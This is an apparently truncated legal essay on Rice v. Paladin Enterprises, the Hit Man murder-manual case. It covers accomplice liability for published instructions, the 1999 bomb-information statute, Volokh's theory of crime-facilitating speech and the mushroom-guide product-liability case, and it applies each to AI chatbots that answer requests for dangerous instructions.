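# Rice v. Paladin Enterprises and liability for AI outputs that give dangerous instructions

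## The murders, the manual and the lawsuit

*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* is a 1997 decision of the US Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Maryland. The court held that the First Amendment's protection of speech and the press did not bar the families of three murder victims from suing the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual on contract killing that the murderer had bought by mail and followed. Judge J. Michael Luttig (1997), in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc*, wrote for all three judges that the court had found no case with comparable facts, either in the briefs or through its own research. That rarity helps explain why people now cite the decision about chatbots, which can also give a stranger step-by-step help with a crime. The ruling only allowed the suit to go to trial, and the trial never took place.

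### The legal terms

The First Amendment restrains government. It applied to the families' lawsuit, even though they were private people seeking money from a private company, because a court uses the power of the state when it orders someone to pay damages for speech. The Supreme Court settled this in *New York Times v. Sullivan*, its 1964 libel decision. Judge Alexander Williams, who heard *Rice* in the federal trial court, started from this rule in his *Amended Memorandum Opinion* of September 1996.

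The families' main claim was aiding and abetting, which means assisting or encouraging another person's wrongful act with the state of mind the law requires. It can be a crime or grounds for a civil suit. Maryland courts define the civil version broadly, so anyone who encourages or assists the wrongdoer "by any means (words, signs, or motions)" may owe damages.

The required state of mind is the harder part. Suppose a shopkeeper sells a crowbar to a burglar. If he wants the burglary to happen and sells the crowbar to help it along, he acts with purpose, also called specific intent. If he only knows that the crowbar will be used in a burglary, he has knowledge, and it can matter a good deal whether he knows this about the particular customer or only knows that some of his customers are burglars. If he never considered the misuse but a reasonable shopkeeper could have expected it, the misuse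 was foreseeable. Foreseeability is an element of negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take the care owed to the injured person. Strict product liability requires no proof of fault, so the maker or seller of a defective product pays for the harm it causes even if they were careful.

Criminal aiding and abetting generally requires purpose. Luttig, following a well-known opinion by Judge Learned Hand, described the civil standard as lower because the crime need only be a natural consequence of what the defendant did. He assumed that Maryland made the same distinction. The families also pleaded negligence, strict liability and civil conspiracy.

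### The killings

On the night of March 3, 1993, James Perry, a contract killer from Detroit, murdered Mildred Horn, her eight-year-old son Trevor and Trevor's nurse, Janice Saunders, at the Horns' home in Silver Spring, Maryland. Perry did not know the victims. Mildred's ex-husband, Lawrence Horn, a former recording engineer and producer at Motown Records, had hired him through a cousin.

The motive was money. Trevor was quadriplegic, and a trust held about $2 million from the settlement of a claim over the injuries that had paralysed him. If Trevor and his mother both died, the money would go to Lawrence, who was in debt. But witnesses at a later trial put his expected inheritance at $1.4 million, The Washington Times (2001) reported. The parties to the civil suit later described the plot as a plan to kill Mildred and Trevor. Saunders was on duty that night.

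A Maryland jury convicted Perry of three murders and conspiracy in 1995, and he received a death sentence. Horn was convicted in 1996 and received three life terms. In 1999 Maryland's highest court threw out Perry's conviction because prosecutors had used a secret recording of a 22-second telephone call between the two men. The Village Voice's *Can a Book Murder?* corrected a columnist at the same paper who had mistaken this for an acquittal. Perry was retried in 2001 and received three life terms. Both men died in prison.

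### The book

On or about January 24, 1992, more than thirteen months before the murders, Perry answered a catalogue advertisement for *Hit Man: A Technical Manual for Independent Contractors* and ordered it with a second manual, on silencers. Paladin Press, a mail-order house in Boulder, Colorado, sold both. Time's *Murder by the Book* reports that Peder Lund, a former Green Beret captain, founded Paladin in 1970 with a partner who later left to start the magazine *Soldier of Fortune*.

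Paladin published *Hit Man* in 1983 and sold about 13,000 copies. Its catalogue presented the author, Rex Feral, as a working assassin. Rex Feral was the pseudonym of a divorced mother who had made up much of the material, drawing on mystery novels and films.

Most bookshops did not carry the book. According to Luttig, a reader typically requested Paladin's catalogue using a form from an advertisement in a specialised magazine, chose the title from a list and posted a second form to order it. The book cost $10. Its catalogue entry ended with "For academic study only", and a notice inside the book warned that making a silencer without a federal licence was a crime and disclaimed responsibility for any misuse.

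Luttig listed more than a dozen points at which Perry's conduct matched the manual. They cover how he found a client and took expense money in advance, travelled and lodged under false details, chose and altered the weapon, carried out the killings, staged the scene and disposed of evidence. Police found a copy of the manual in Perry's apartment. So many matches are good evidence that he used the book, but weaker evidence that he needed it. The publishing lawyer Martin Garbus told Publishers Weekly, in *Paladin Press Pays Millions to Settle Hit Man Case* (1999), that it was "nonsense" to think the book held secrets unavailable elsewhere. Paladin could have based its defense on this point, but at first it chose not to.

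### What each side conceded

The families sued Paladin and Lund in federal court in late December 1995, after Perry's conviction and before Horn's trial, as Westword's *Death Sentences* reported a few weeks later. The lead plaintiff, Vivian Rice, was Mildred Horn's sister.

The defendants asked for summary judgment, a ruling without trial that a court gives when no disputed fact could change the result. They argued that the First Amendment was a complete defence, whatever they had intended by publishing the book. To isolate that question, the two sides signed a stipulation, a list of facts they agreed to treat as true for this motion only.

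Paladin conceded that its marketing strategy was "intended to attract and assist criminals and would-be criminals" who wanted instructions, and that it "intended and had knowledge" that such people would use the two books, "upon receipt", to plan and carry out murder for hire. It also conceded that it had assisted Perry in these murders by selling him the books.

The families conceded in return that Paladin wanted to sell as many copies as possible to the public at large. The stipulation lists the lawful buyers:

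- authors writing about crime
- police officers and agencies
- people who read about crime for entertainment
- people who fantasise about crimes they never go on to commit
- criminologists and others who study criminals

Both sides also agreed that Paladin had no contact with Perry beyond his order, no contact with Horn, and no specific knowledge that either man planned a crime. Paladin accepted, for the motion, that it had acted with purpose and had knowledge about an unidentified group of buyers, but nobody alleged that it knew anything about Perry, the buyer who committed the murders.

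Each side reserved the right to contest every statement at any later stage. The families could still argue that the lawful readers were irrelevant, and Paladin that the book passed the *Brandenburg* test, the Supreme Court's 1969 rule that advocacy of lawbreaking is protected unless it is directed to producing imminent lawless action and likely to produce it.

Intent is normally a question for a jury, so a dispute about Paladin's intent could have defeated its motion. By signing the document, Paladin granted the families' version for the sake of argument and left the judge with only a question of law. A win would have spared it a trial before jurors who had read *Hit Man*, and would have protected other publishers whatever their motives. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, a press-rights group, said in its report on the July 1996 hearing that Paladin had made the concession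 solely to argue for dismissal before trial.

This plan was risky because a court that rejected the defence would do so on the worst facts the defendant could have supplied. Paladin tried to soften those facts by telling Williams that it had "intended" criminal use only in the sense that it knew criminals would be among the book's many kinds of buyers. Williams accepted this reading. Luttig rejected it because one party cannot rewrite a joint stipulation alone, and because a court deciding summary judgment must read the record in favour of the side that opposes the motion. Paladin also argued on appeal that the families had conceded the book's informational value, but Luttig replied that they had conceded only which buyers Paladin hoped to reach.

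### Judge Williams rules for the publisher

At the July hearing, Williams had asked how the manual differed in practice from gangster rap, which the First Amendment protects. He ruled for Paladin on August 30, 1996, partly because he believed Maryland had no civil action for aiding and abetting. Both sides wrote to him the next day to say that it did. A week after the ruling, he replaced the opinion with one holding instead that no reported decision had extended the claim to circumstances like these, and that a federal court applying state law could not be the first to do so.

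Williams went through the kinds of speech that receive little or no constitutional protection: obscenity, fighting words, libel, commercial speech and incitement. Only incitement could conceivably fit, so he applied *Brandenburg*. Paladin had conceded that criminals would use the book, but not that it intended Perry to kill immediately, and Perry had waited a year. Williams found that nothing in the text ordered anyone to do anything at any particular time. He compared the suit with earlier ones over films, broadcasts and songs that people had imitated, in which the courts had found no incitement. He saw "no difference", although those works were not instruction manuals.

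He called the book "reprehensible and devoid of any significant redeeming social value", but he declined to create a new category of unprotected speech for words that aid and abet murder. He also remarked that the internet was already raising further questions of this kind.

Williams also reasoned that *Hit Man* did not tend to incite violence, because only one reader of its 13,000 copies had used it to kill in ten years. This argument was weak even in 1996, because it counted only the reader the court knew about. In September 2000 an Oregon woman, Bobby Joe Wilson, sued Paladin for $4.7 million after an attack by men who had reportedly used the manual, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, in *'Hit Man' publisher sued again by a victim of manual user* (2000).

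### Reversal and settlement

The Fourth Circuit reversed Williams on November 10, 1997, holding that the First Amendment gives no complete defence to a publisher who means to assist a crime and supplies instructions for it. The court sent the case back for trial and left the negligence and strict liability claims for Williams to consider first. Paladin's lawyer, Lee Levine, complained in the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Appellate court reverses dismissal of 'hit man manual' case* (1997) that the judges had let their dislike of the book decide the case. *The Village Voice* reported that *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post*, ABC and America Online were among those that backed Paladin in court.

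On April 20, 1998, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Such a refusal leaves the lower court's decision in place but is not a ruling on whether that decision was correct. The Los Angeles Times (1998) reported that a jury could now decide on damages.

The parties settled on Friday, May 21, 1999, three days before that jury was due to begin work. The sum is not certain. The families wanted it kept private, and the Los Angeles Times' *Publisher of 'Hit Man' Manual Agrees to Settle Suit Over Triple Slaying* described it only as a multimillion-dollar payment. Publishers Weekly reported a rumour of about $5 million, and LibelLetter's *MediaLawLetter June 1999* (1999), a bulletin for media lawyers, noted that several news outlets had given the same figure and named Paladin's insurer as the payer.

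Paladin also agreed to stop selling *Hit Man*. The families' lawyer, Howard Siegel, said they would not have settled otherwise. He told the Los Angeles Times that Paladin would also give money to two charities chosen by the families, a term that neither Publishers Weekly nor LibelLetter mentioned. Paladin was to hand over its remaining stock, but according to LibelLetter, all 700 copies had reportedly sold by the day of the announcement, and an anarchist group had put the text online.

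Paladin's editorial director, Jon Ford, told Publishers Weekly that the company's insurer had decided to settle because it was cheaper than paying for a trial and appeals. He said Paladin depended on the insurer's money and had to go along. Levine cited the shootings at Columbine High School a month earlier. He had asked for a postponement because of them, but the judge refused.

No jury ever found Paladin liable for the murders, and no court entered a judgment against it, though many accounts say otherwise. Publishers Weekly wrote that a publisher had been "held liable" for a reader's crime, apparently for the first time. Cederqvist (1998), in *[US] court finds publisher liable for aiding and abetting murder*, has the error in the headline, but the note beneath it correctly reports that Paladin *could* be held liable. The confusion is understandable, since Luttig wrote that the stipulated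 facts established Paladin's liability unless the First Amendment barred it. But Paladin had stipulated those facts for one motion only. At trial it could have denied that it meant to help murderers, or that its book had made any difference to Perry, and the families would have had to prove both. Wilson's suit in Oregon also ended in a settlement, in 2002.

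## Why the Fourth Circuit allowed the suit

No jury ever heard the case, so its importance lies in Luttig's argument for letting one hear it. Some steps in that argument are stronger than others. He started from the rule that government can punish speech that forms part of a crime. He extended that rule to printed instructions, then to civil damages, and finally explained why *Brandenburg* did not protect a murder manual.

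### From picket lines to printed instructions

The court started with *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.*, a 1949 Supreme Court case about unionised distributors who picketed a company to force it into an illegal business arrangement. The distributors argued that picketing was speech. Justice Hugo Black, whom Luttig called a First Amendment absolutist, answered that illegal conduct does not become lawful just because people carry it out partly through words. Without this rule, no government could punish extortion, perjury, threats or conspiracy, which consist largely of words.

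A person can also aid a crime with words. The Department of Justice (1997) gave the example of a bank's blueprints in a report to Congress on bomb-making information, which Luttig cited throughout his opinion. A professor may give the blueprints to architecture students, but someone who gives them to robbers in order to help them is an accomplice if the robbery takes place, even if he copied the blueprints from a textbook. On this view, Paladin could not avoid liability merely by showing that Perry might have found the same information elsewhere.

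Luttig's closest precedent was *United States v. Barnett*, decided in 1982 by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Barnett sold instructions by mail order for making an illegal drug. The buyer paid $10, also received the name of a chemical supplier, and had no other contact with Barnett. The Ninth Circuit held that Barnett did not automatically have a First Amendment defence just because he had used the printed word. Luttig called the case "indistinguishable in principle" from *Rice*.

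*Barnett* is a weaker precedent than that phrase suggests. Barnett was challenging a search warrant, not a conviction, so the judges had to decide only whether the police had probable cause. The Department of Justice also doubted that such an arm's-length sale is enough to make the seller an accomplice, though it treated this as a question of how the crime is defined rather than a constitutional one.

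Most of the other precedents concerned tax evasion. In *United States v. Freeman* (1985), Anthony Kennedy, then a Ninth Circuit judge, wrote that the jury should have heard about the First Amendment where a tax protester had arguably only attacked the tax laws in general at his seminars, but that it was irrelevant where he had helped people prepare false returns. The Fourth Circuit had also rejected a First Amendment defense that year in *United States v. Kelley*, where a man had told a meeting how to fill in false forms and supplied the paperwork. Many of these defendants dealt with their listeners face to face, but in *United States v. Buttorff* (1978) another appeals court upheld convictions for advice given at large public gatherings to people the speakers had not met.

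These were all criminal cases, but the families were suing for damages. Luttig admitted that there was "considerably less authority" on civil suits and assumed that a state may let people sue over speech that it could prosecute. He pointed to libel, where the Supreme Court applies the same standard of fault in criminal and civil cases. Even if the assumption did not always hold, he thought it must hold where the state's interest is as strong as its interest in preventing murder.

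This step needed more argument than Luttig gave it. A prosecutor must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, while a civil plaintiff usually has to show only that a claim is more likely true than not. A jury disgusted by a book could therefore find bad intent on fairly weak evidence. The Department of Justice suggested an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing evidence", for proving a publisher's intent in a civil case, but Luttig did not adopt it.

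### Why *Brandenburg* did not protect the manual

In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had spoken of possible revenge against the government. Williams had read the decision as protecting anyone who "advocates or teaches" crime without inciting it. Luttig replied that Williams had overlooked the word "abstract". The Supreme Court had protected "mere abstract teaching" that violence is morally right or necessary, which it contrasted with preparing a group for violent action and "steeling" it to act. In Luttig's view, *Hit Man* prepared its readers with technical instructions and steeled them with prose that dismissed their moral doubts one by one.

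Luttig conceded that *Brandenburg* is hard to interpret. The short, unsigned opinion distinguishes abstract teaching from preparation for violence, and advocacy from incitement to imminent lawbreaking, but doesn't explain how the two distinctions fit together. The justices may have meant that preparing people for violence loses protection only if it also incites them to act at once. Luttig answered that, if so, they meant this only for political advocacy, the only kind of speech before them. Otherwise they would have rewritten the criminal law in a few paragraphs, and no lower court had read the opinion that way.

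The Department of Justice used tax fraud to illustrate the problem. Someone who teaches a friend in October how to cheat on a return due in April has helped with the fraud, although nothing illegal will happen for six months. If *Brandenburg* governed instruction as well as advocacy, the teacher would be immune, and so would anyone else who helped plan a crime well in advance.

Perry's delay of more than thirteen months makes this distinction important. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), the Supreme Court protected an anti-war demonstrator who had shouted about taking the street later, because he had at most called for illegal action "at some indefinite future time". A crime more than a year away would be very hard to call imminent under that rule. The delay does not defeat a claim of aiding and abetting, because instructions can remain useful for as long as the criminal keeps them.

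In footnote 11, Luttig wrote that even if *Brandenburg* applied, the court could not rule out incitement as a matter of law, because Paladin had stipulated that it intended criminals to use the book "upon receipt". This fallback argument is the weakest part of the opinion. The phrase described only what Paladin intended, Paladin had reserved its *Brandenburg* argument, and Perry's delay weighed against finding incitement to imminent crime. The argument would be of little use against a defendant who had not made that stipulation.

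### Purpose, and how a jury could find it

Luttig saw a danger in applying ordinary accomplice law to publishers, especially in civil cases, where the standard of intent is lower. A chemistry publisher can foresee that some reader will misuse a textbook. He therefore accepted that the First Amendment may sometimes forbid liability based on "mere foreseeability or knowledge" that information could be misused. He later assumed that this limit protects the publishers of ordinary how-to books.

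He did not decide how far the limit extends, because Paladin had stipulated that it acted with purpose, and he was confident that purpose would satisfy any standard the Constitution might impose. He reasoned from *New York Times v. Sullivan*, which lets public officials recover damages from a newspaper that recklessly disregarded the truth. Since the Constitution can allow liability for recklessly harming a reputation, he argued, it must also allow liability for purposely helping someone commit murder.

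The stipulation applied only to one motion, so Luttig also explained how the families could prove Paladin's purpose at trial without it. He gave four grounds and thought they would be enough together, though perhaps not separately.

The simplest reason for allowing the suit was the book's declared aim. *Hit Man* describes itself as "an instruction book on murder", and a jury could conclude that its publisher shared that aim.

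The book also promotes murder as a career. To explain why this mattered, Luttig relied on *Wisconsin v. Mitchell*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision that lets courts use protected speech as evidence of motive or intent. Paladin could not be held liable merely for praising contract killers, but a jury could consider the praise as evidence of why it published the instructions. Paladin argued that the book was essentially a comic book that nobody could take seriously. Luttig, who had read it repeatedly, called that argument disingenuous.

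Paladin's marketing also suggested that it intended to assist murderers. In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court had allowed a jury to infer from a drug distributor's sales methods that it meant to assist an illegal business. Paladin's catalogue promised to reveal how a professional killer avoids capture. Luttig thought a jury could take the "academic study" disclaimer as a joke meant to entice buyers, and that the mail-order process selected for people attracted to killing. A jury might even find that Paladin had in effect sold the book only to murderers and would-be murderers, which would be legally the same as handing it to someone known to be interested in murder. Paladin had effectively conceded that it could be liable if a jury found this.

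The last ground was that the book had no genuine lawful use. Paladin suggested that the book informed the police and entertained law-abiding readers, but Luttig said a jury could reject both suggestions as implausible.

The first two grounds are solid, but the claims about readers are overstated. It is very unlikely that most of the 13,000 buyers were would-be murderers, and the families had conceded that Paladin also wanted lawful customers. A more careful argument would be that Paladin wanted criminals among its customers and wrote its advertising to attract them. That is enough to show purpose, even if most buyers were harmless.

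Paladin made no such stipulation in Bobby Joe Wilson's later suit in Oregon, and a federal court still allowed the claims to proceed. *Hit Man Manual*, Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia entry on the book, reports that the court found Paladin's intent clear from the content and marketing. But the court was judging the same book, so we can infer little from its ruling about how a less extreme manual would fare.

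### The media's fears and the questions left open

The media companies that supported Paladin warned that no music, video, book or newspaper article would be safe if the suit went ahead. They had reason to worry about copycat claims, in which someone blames a crime or an accident on a work that depicted something similar. Hauprich's *A Triple Homicide, a Book Publisher, and the First Amendment* surveys earlier suits of this kind, including three that failed. A boy who had killed a neighbour sued three television networks, claiming they had addicted him to violence. Parents sued the singer Ozzy Osbourne over their son's suicide, and the family of a murdered police officer sued the rapper Tupac Shakur because the killer had been listening to his album.

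Luttig answered that *Rice* would not revive such claims, because film-makers and musicians do not intend to help anyone commit the crimes they depict. There will almost never be outside evidence of such intent, and the work itself will usually have an obvious lawful purpose. He assumed that news reporting could never support liability for aiding and abetting, however explicit it was. He left open whether publishers could be liable for manuals on activities that are lawful, or lawful in some circumstances, but thought that suits against them had only a remote chance of reaching trial.

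His answer protects a publisher whose good intentions are obvious from the start, but it offers less protection to one whose work is both detailed and repellent. If that publisher's motives are in doubt, a judge may leave the question to a jury, and a trial is expensive even for a defendant who wins.

In footnote 4, Luttig also declined to address the negligence and strict liability claims, which need no proof of purpose, and because the case settled, the Fourth Circuit never considered them. The negligence claim would have conflicted with the limit that Luttig had assumed, because negligence rests on foreseeability. Strict liability requires even less. *Rice* therefore gives no support to a plaintiff who can show only that a publisher was careless or that its product was dangerous.

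### The critics and the best reply

In "*Hit Man*: The Fourth Circuit's Mistake", a law-review note, Gregory Akselrud (1999) argued that the court recognised the *Brandenburg* standard but refused to apply it. In his view, the court relied instead on a few criminal cases and a bill that Congress had failed to pass. He also thought the decision conflicted with *Herceg v. Hustler Magazine* (1987), in which another federal appeals court held that a magazine that had described a dangerous sexual practice was not liable for inciting a teenager's death.

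The October tax lesson is a good answer to the complaint about *Brandenburg*. A rule that requires imminence before the law can punish instruction would protect most people who help to plan crimes. The Department of Justice also explained that advocacy deserves the stricter test because it is close to political debate and its link to any actual crime is usually remote. Neither reason applies to instructions for avoiding arrest after a contract killing. *Herceg* is easier to reconcile with *Rice* than Akselrud suggested, because the plaintiffs in the earlier publishing cases had not shown that the publisher wanted anyone to commit a crime. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*, Beth Fagan (2000) weighed the value of criminal manuals against their danger and proposed holding a publisher liable only if it actually intended to assist crime.

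Akselrud had a stronger argument about the criminal cases. Luttig wrote as though the precedents settled the matter, but the Department of Justice was more cautious. It called publication to unknown readers, the situation in *Rice*, the "more difficult question", and found few if any cases directly on point. Such a publisher has no joint venture with any reader, and the same text may be just as dangerous when someone publishes it for innocent reasons.

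The department relied mainly on *Haig v. Agee* (1981), in which the Supreme Court denied protection to a former CIA employee who had exposed secret agents with the declared purpose of obstructing intelligence work. But the Court did not say whether a bad purpose would have been enough if the names had already been public. So *Rice* is better understood as reasonably extending accomplice law than as simply applying settled rules, as Luttig described it.

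### The 1997 report and the statute that followed

The Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995 led to the department's report. Within hours of the attack, someone posted instructions for a similar bomb online. Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed making it a crime to distribute such information while intending or knowing that it would likely be used for a crime. The Senate agreed, but House and Senate negotiators replaced her proposal with a study.

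The department found that the Library of Congress held at least 50 publications substantially devoted to making explosives and similar weapons, and that a single website listed more than 110 texts. Respectable sources could also help criminals, and one bomber told investigators that he had worked from an article in *Reader's Digest*. A general ban would do little good because the same facts would remain available elsewhere, and it would almost certainly violate the First Amendment. The department recommended a narrower law that depended on the state of mind of the person giving the instructions.

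Senator Joe Biden had raised the case of a buyer who says he wants a bomb manual to commit a crime. The seller may not share that aim, so a law that required a criminal purpose would not cover him. A law that required knowledge might not cover him either, because knowing a future event usually means being practically certain that it will happen. The department proposed asking instead what the seller knew about the buyer's present intention. He would be liable if he was aware of a "high probability" that the buyer meant to commit a crime. This rule would also do little damage to free speech, because the seller could refuse that one customer and keep selling to everyone else.

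The department warned against a looser standard, under which a seller would be guilty if he had "reasonable cause to believe" that someone would misuse the information. Under that standard, a person who posted technical material to an online group might stop posting altogether because one subscriber often expressed hatred of the government.

Congress enacted a modified version in 1999 as 18 U.S.C. 842(p). The law covers explosives, destructive devices and weapons of mass destruction, a category that includes chemical, biological and radiological weapons. As the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) explains, it creates two offences, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years:

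- teaching, demonstrating or distributing information about making or using such weapons, with the intent that someone use it for a federal crime of violence
- giving the same kind of instruction or information to a person while knowing that this person intends to use it for a federal crime of violence

Most of *Hit Man* would fall outside this law, since ordinary guns, knives and false identities are not among the weapons it covers.

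In *United States v. Featherston* (1972), a federal appeals court applied an older statute that prohibits teaching the use of explosives for a civil disorder. The defendant had taught members of a particular group to build bombs for a disorder they expected, and the court rejected his First Amendment defence. It read the statute as requiring that the teacher intend or know that the students will use the lessons in a civil disorder. Similar facts could now support a charge under either part of 842(p), if the planned crime was a federal crime of violence.

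Companies as well as individuals can commit both offences, and the Congressional Research Service considered it clear that the law covers distribution over the internet. To convict an AI company of the first offence, a prosecutor would have to prove that the company wanted its system's answers to serve a violent crime, not just that it expected a few of its many users to misuse them. The Department of Justice insisted that intent here must mean a conscious purpose, so that the law would not reach encyclopedia publishers and explosives manufacturers, who can also foresee misuse. The maker of a general-purpose system is in much the same position. A business that advertised a chatbot to extremists as a bomb-making tutor would be in a different position, and prosecutors could use its marketing as evidence of intent, much as Luttig proposed to use Paladin's.

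The second offence is closer to what can happen in a chat. A user who announces a planned bombing and asks for instructions resembles Biden's buyer. But a chatbot may answer before any employee has seen the conversation, whereas a shop assistant hears the customer. The prosecutor would need to show that the company knew of the plan when its system replied, which probably means that someone acting for the company knew. The case would be much stronger if safety staff had read an earlier message about the plan and left the account open.

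Knowledge is a harder question when a company has never reviewed its users' chats. The department treats awareness of a high probability as knowledge. In 1996 the Ninth Circuit held that such awareness is enough only when a defendant deliberately avoids learning the truth, and that prosecutors must otherwise prove actual knowledge. Under that rule, a company that simply did not review chats would have a good defence, but one that had stopped reviewing them to remain ignorant might not.

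## Dangerous information published without criminal purpose

The 1999 statute does not cover someone who publishes bomb-making details but neither intends a crime nor knows that a particular reader plans one. Most dangerous information comes from people in that position, such as chemists, novelists, reporters and security researchers. A victim can recover damages from them only if knowledge, negligence or the sale of a defective product can substitute for purpose.

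### Volokh's theory of crime-facilitating speech

In *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (*Stanford Law Review*, 2005), Eugene Volokh argued that *Hit Man* is one of a much larger group of cases. He defined crime-facilitating speech as any communication that, intentionally or not, conveys information that helps someone commit a crime, a civil wrong or suicide, or get away with it. The definition covers a newspaper that names a witness, a researcher who describes a flaw in an operating system and a driver who flashes his lights to warn others of a speed trap. A judge thinking only about a murder manual might hold publishers liable whenever they know that a text will help some criminals, but that rule would also apply to the researcher.

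Volokh thought such speech could do harm. Advocacy has to work on people over time, and others can argue against it, but someone who already wants to commit a crime may need to read the instructions only once. The problem he saw was that most of this information is "dual-use", a term he took from arms control for goods with both military and civilian uses. The details that help a criminal often help everyone else too. For example, if a critic says that a security system is easy to defeat, few people will believe him until he shows how.

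The publisher usually cannot tell the two kinds of reader apart. Volokh pointed out that a shopkeeper commits a crime by selling alcohol to a customer he knows is under age, but a brewer who supplies distributors in a college town does not, even though he can be quite certain that some of the beer will reach minors. He argued that a publisher who knows only that some unidentified readers will misuse a book should have the same freedom as the brewer.

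Courts have not always protected dangerous information published without a criminal purpose. Volokh counted three federal appeals decisions that denied protection to people who knowingly helped with bomb-making, illegal bookmaking or the circumvention of copy protection. Three other appellate courts held that newspapers had no First Amendment right to publish a crime witness's name when this might expose the witness to attack, even without evidence that the paper wanted any harm. In one of those cases, *Hyde v. City of Columbia* (1982), a Missouri court thought negligence was enough for liability.

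### Why Volokh distrusts tests of intent

Luttig's solution was to protect publishers who only know about misuse and let juries punish those who want it. Volokh thought that very few publishers want it. He suspected that Paladin wanted to make money and would have preferred that no reader kill anyone, if only because a murder would bring legal trouble. If so, Paladin had knowledge but not purpose, strictly defined. This account is a little too generous, because Paladin courted criminals in its catalogue, but Volokh was right to distinguish being indifferent to murder from wanting it.

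Volokh worried most about how juries would decide what a writer intended, because the best evidence is often what the writer has said about politics. Suppose a biochemist believes that a banned drug should be legal and also writes about how people make it. A jury could treat his opinions as proof that he meant the article to help drug-makers, so he might stop voicing those opinions or not publish the article. Volokh thought Luttig was wrong to treat news reporters as safe from liability, because a reporter who had often attacked copyright law and then wrote about a pirate website would face the same inference.

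Volokh also argued that motive changes neither the harm nor the value of a text. Two reporters might publish similar stories about a secret subpoena, one regretting that the suspect may escape and the other hoping that he does. This argument is less persuasive, because criminal law often treats people differently for the same act based on what they wanted, and Volokh's own proposal depends on what a speaker knows.

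A purpose test would also fail to cover people who publish dangerous instructions without intending to help criminals. After Paladin withdrew *Hit Man*, for example, people posted the text online to protest against censorship.

### Three exceptions and three tests

Volokh would let the government punish speech that substantially helps criminals in only three situations:

- the speaker addresses one person or a few people and knows that they are likely to use the information for a crime
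- the information has almost no lawful use, as with other people's passwords or social security numbers
- the information could help someone cause extraordinary harm, such as a nuclear or biological attack, even if it also has lawful uses

He was confident about the first and tentative about the other two.

A chemistry textbook that explains explosives fits none of Volokh's exceptions to First Amendment protection. If the police tell its publisher that they found a copy in a bomb-maker's home, the publisher knows about the danger but still has no way to sell the book only to honest chemists, so Volokh would protect the book.

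Volokh would not protect a retired burglar who tells a friend how to disable an alarm, even if the burglar urges him to give up the plan, wants no share of the proceeds and helps only out of friendship. The burglar has no criminal purpose, but his only listener is planning a burglary, so a ban would not burden law-abiding people. Volokh would go further than Luttig needed to, since the speaker's knowledge about one listener would be enough to remove protection. Senator Biden's buyer is the same kind of listener.

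Instructions for mass killing raise a different problem because the author may be a scientist with good motives. Volokh mentions a 2001 paper on a mousepox virus that could resist vaccination. Its publication alerted governments to a threat but also made that threat worse. He would allow a ban on publishing instructions for weapons that could kill tens of thousands of people in one incident, and judges would not need proof of intent or have to estimate the likelihood of an attack. He concedes that such a ban could slow work on defences and would require more trust in government than free-speech law usually allows, so he sets the threshold very high.

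*Hit Man* falls outside all three exceptions. Paladin sold it to strangers, and a murder is not a harm on the scale of a plague. The second exception comes closest to applying, but Volokh disputed Luttig's suggestion that the book had no genuine lawful use. The United States had about 20,000 homicides in 1983, and contract killers probably committed very few of them, so most of the book's buyers must have had some other reason to read it. He compared them to the buyers of a travel guide to Antarctica that sold about 45,000 copies a year, mostly to people who would never go there. He accepted that protecting such books might lead to a few deaths, and thought this had to be tolerated as part of having the First Amendment.

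Volokh would apply the same limits to civil damages as to criminal punishment. A builder who uses explosives keeps the profit from the work, so liability for broken windows gives him a reason to blast only when the work is worth more than the damage. An author receives only a small part of the benefit of useful information, so if he must pay for all the harm, he may not publish even when the total benefit is much larger. This objection is strongest against strict liability, because an author cannot avoid it by being careful.

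### The mushroom guide and the aeronautical chart

*Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) involved claims of both strict liability and negligence. In 1988, two mushroom enthusiasts relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe. Both became critically ill after eating them and needed liver transplants. They alleged that the book was misleading about the most deadly species. Putnam had bought finished copies from a British publisher and had neither written nor edited the text. A Ninth Circuit panel, in an opinion by Judge Joseph Sneed, applied California law and upheld summary judgment for Putnam.

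Sneed reasoned that a book's paper and print may be a product, but its ideas and their expression are not. On this view, product liability could cover a reader poisoned by the dye in a cover but not one poisoned by following the text. Strict liability makes manufacturers bear the cost of accidents that buyers cannot prevent, and Sneed accepted that this may discourage some innovation in tyres or insecticides. He thought the loss would be much worse if authors held back their ideas, because we cannot control how words and ideas spread.

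The plaintiffs proposed a narrower rule for books that teach a physical activity and that readers use while doing something inherently dangerous. Sneed called this limit illusory and doubted that judges could separate a book on how to exercise properly from one on how to live a good life. Judges could surely tell a mushroom guide from moral philosophy, but there are harder cases in between. One earlier suit he cited concerned a reader who died from complications of a published diet.

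Sneed's treatment of aeronautical charts is more important for AI. Several courts had held that these charts are products, including a California court in a case about a chart that omitted the highest ground near a landing site. The plaintiffs in the mushroom case argued that their guide was similar, since both describe nature to someone doing something risky. Sneed replied that a chart is a highly technical tool, like a compass, whereas the guide is like a book on how to use a compass. The distinction is weak, because foragers and pilots both trust their lives to a description. Still, a pilot reads a position or height directly from the chart, much as from an instrument.

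Sneed then added that software might be another example of such a tool if it "fails to yield the result for which it was designed". This was a passing remark in a case unrelated to software. Sneed's description easily covers a program that miscalculates a dose of medicine. A chatbot that gives correct instructions for a weapon is harder to classify. It has failed if its maker designed it to refuse such requests, but it has arguably worked as designed if the maker never tried to prevent such answers. A rule based only on the maker's aims would therefore reward the less careful company.

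The negligence claim failed because Sneed held that a publisher has no duty to investigate the accuracy of its books. A company can take on such a duty, as *Good Housekeeping* magazine did when it examined a product and gave it a guarantee seal, but Putnam had promised nothing similar. Sneed also held that Putnam did not have to print a warning. It could not know what to warn about without checking the text, so requiring a warning would have imposed the duty he had just rejected.

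Strict liability fits the complaint in *Rice* even less well than it fits the mushroom hunters' complaint about wrong information, because the families in *Rice* sued over information that was accurate. A murder manual that works is not defective in the way an inaccurate map is. Judge Luttig left the strict liability claims undecided.

### The "gun for hire" advertisement

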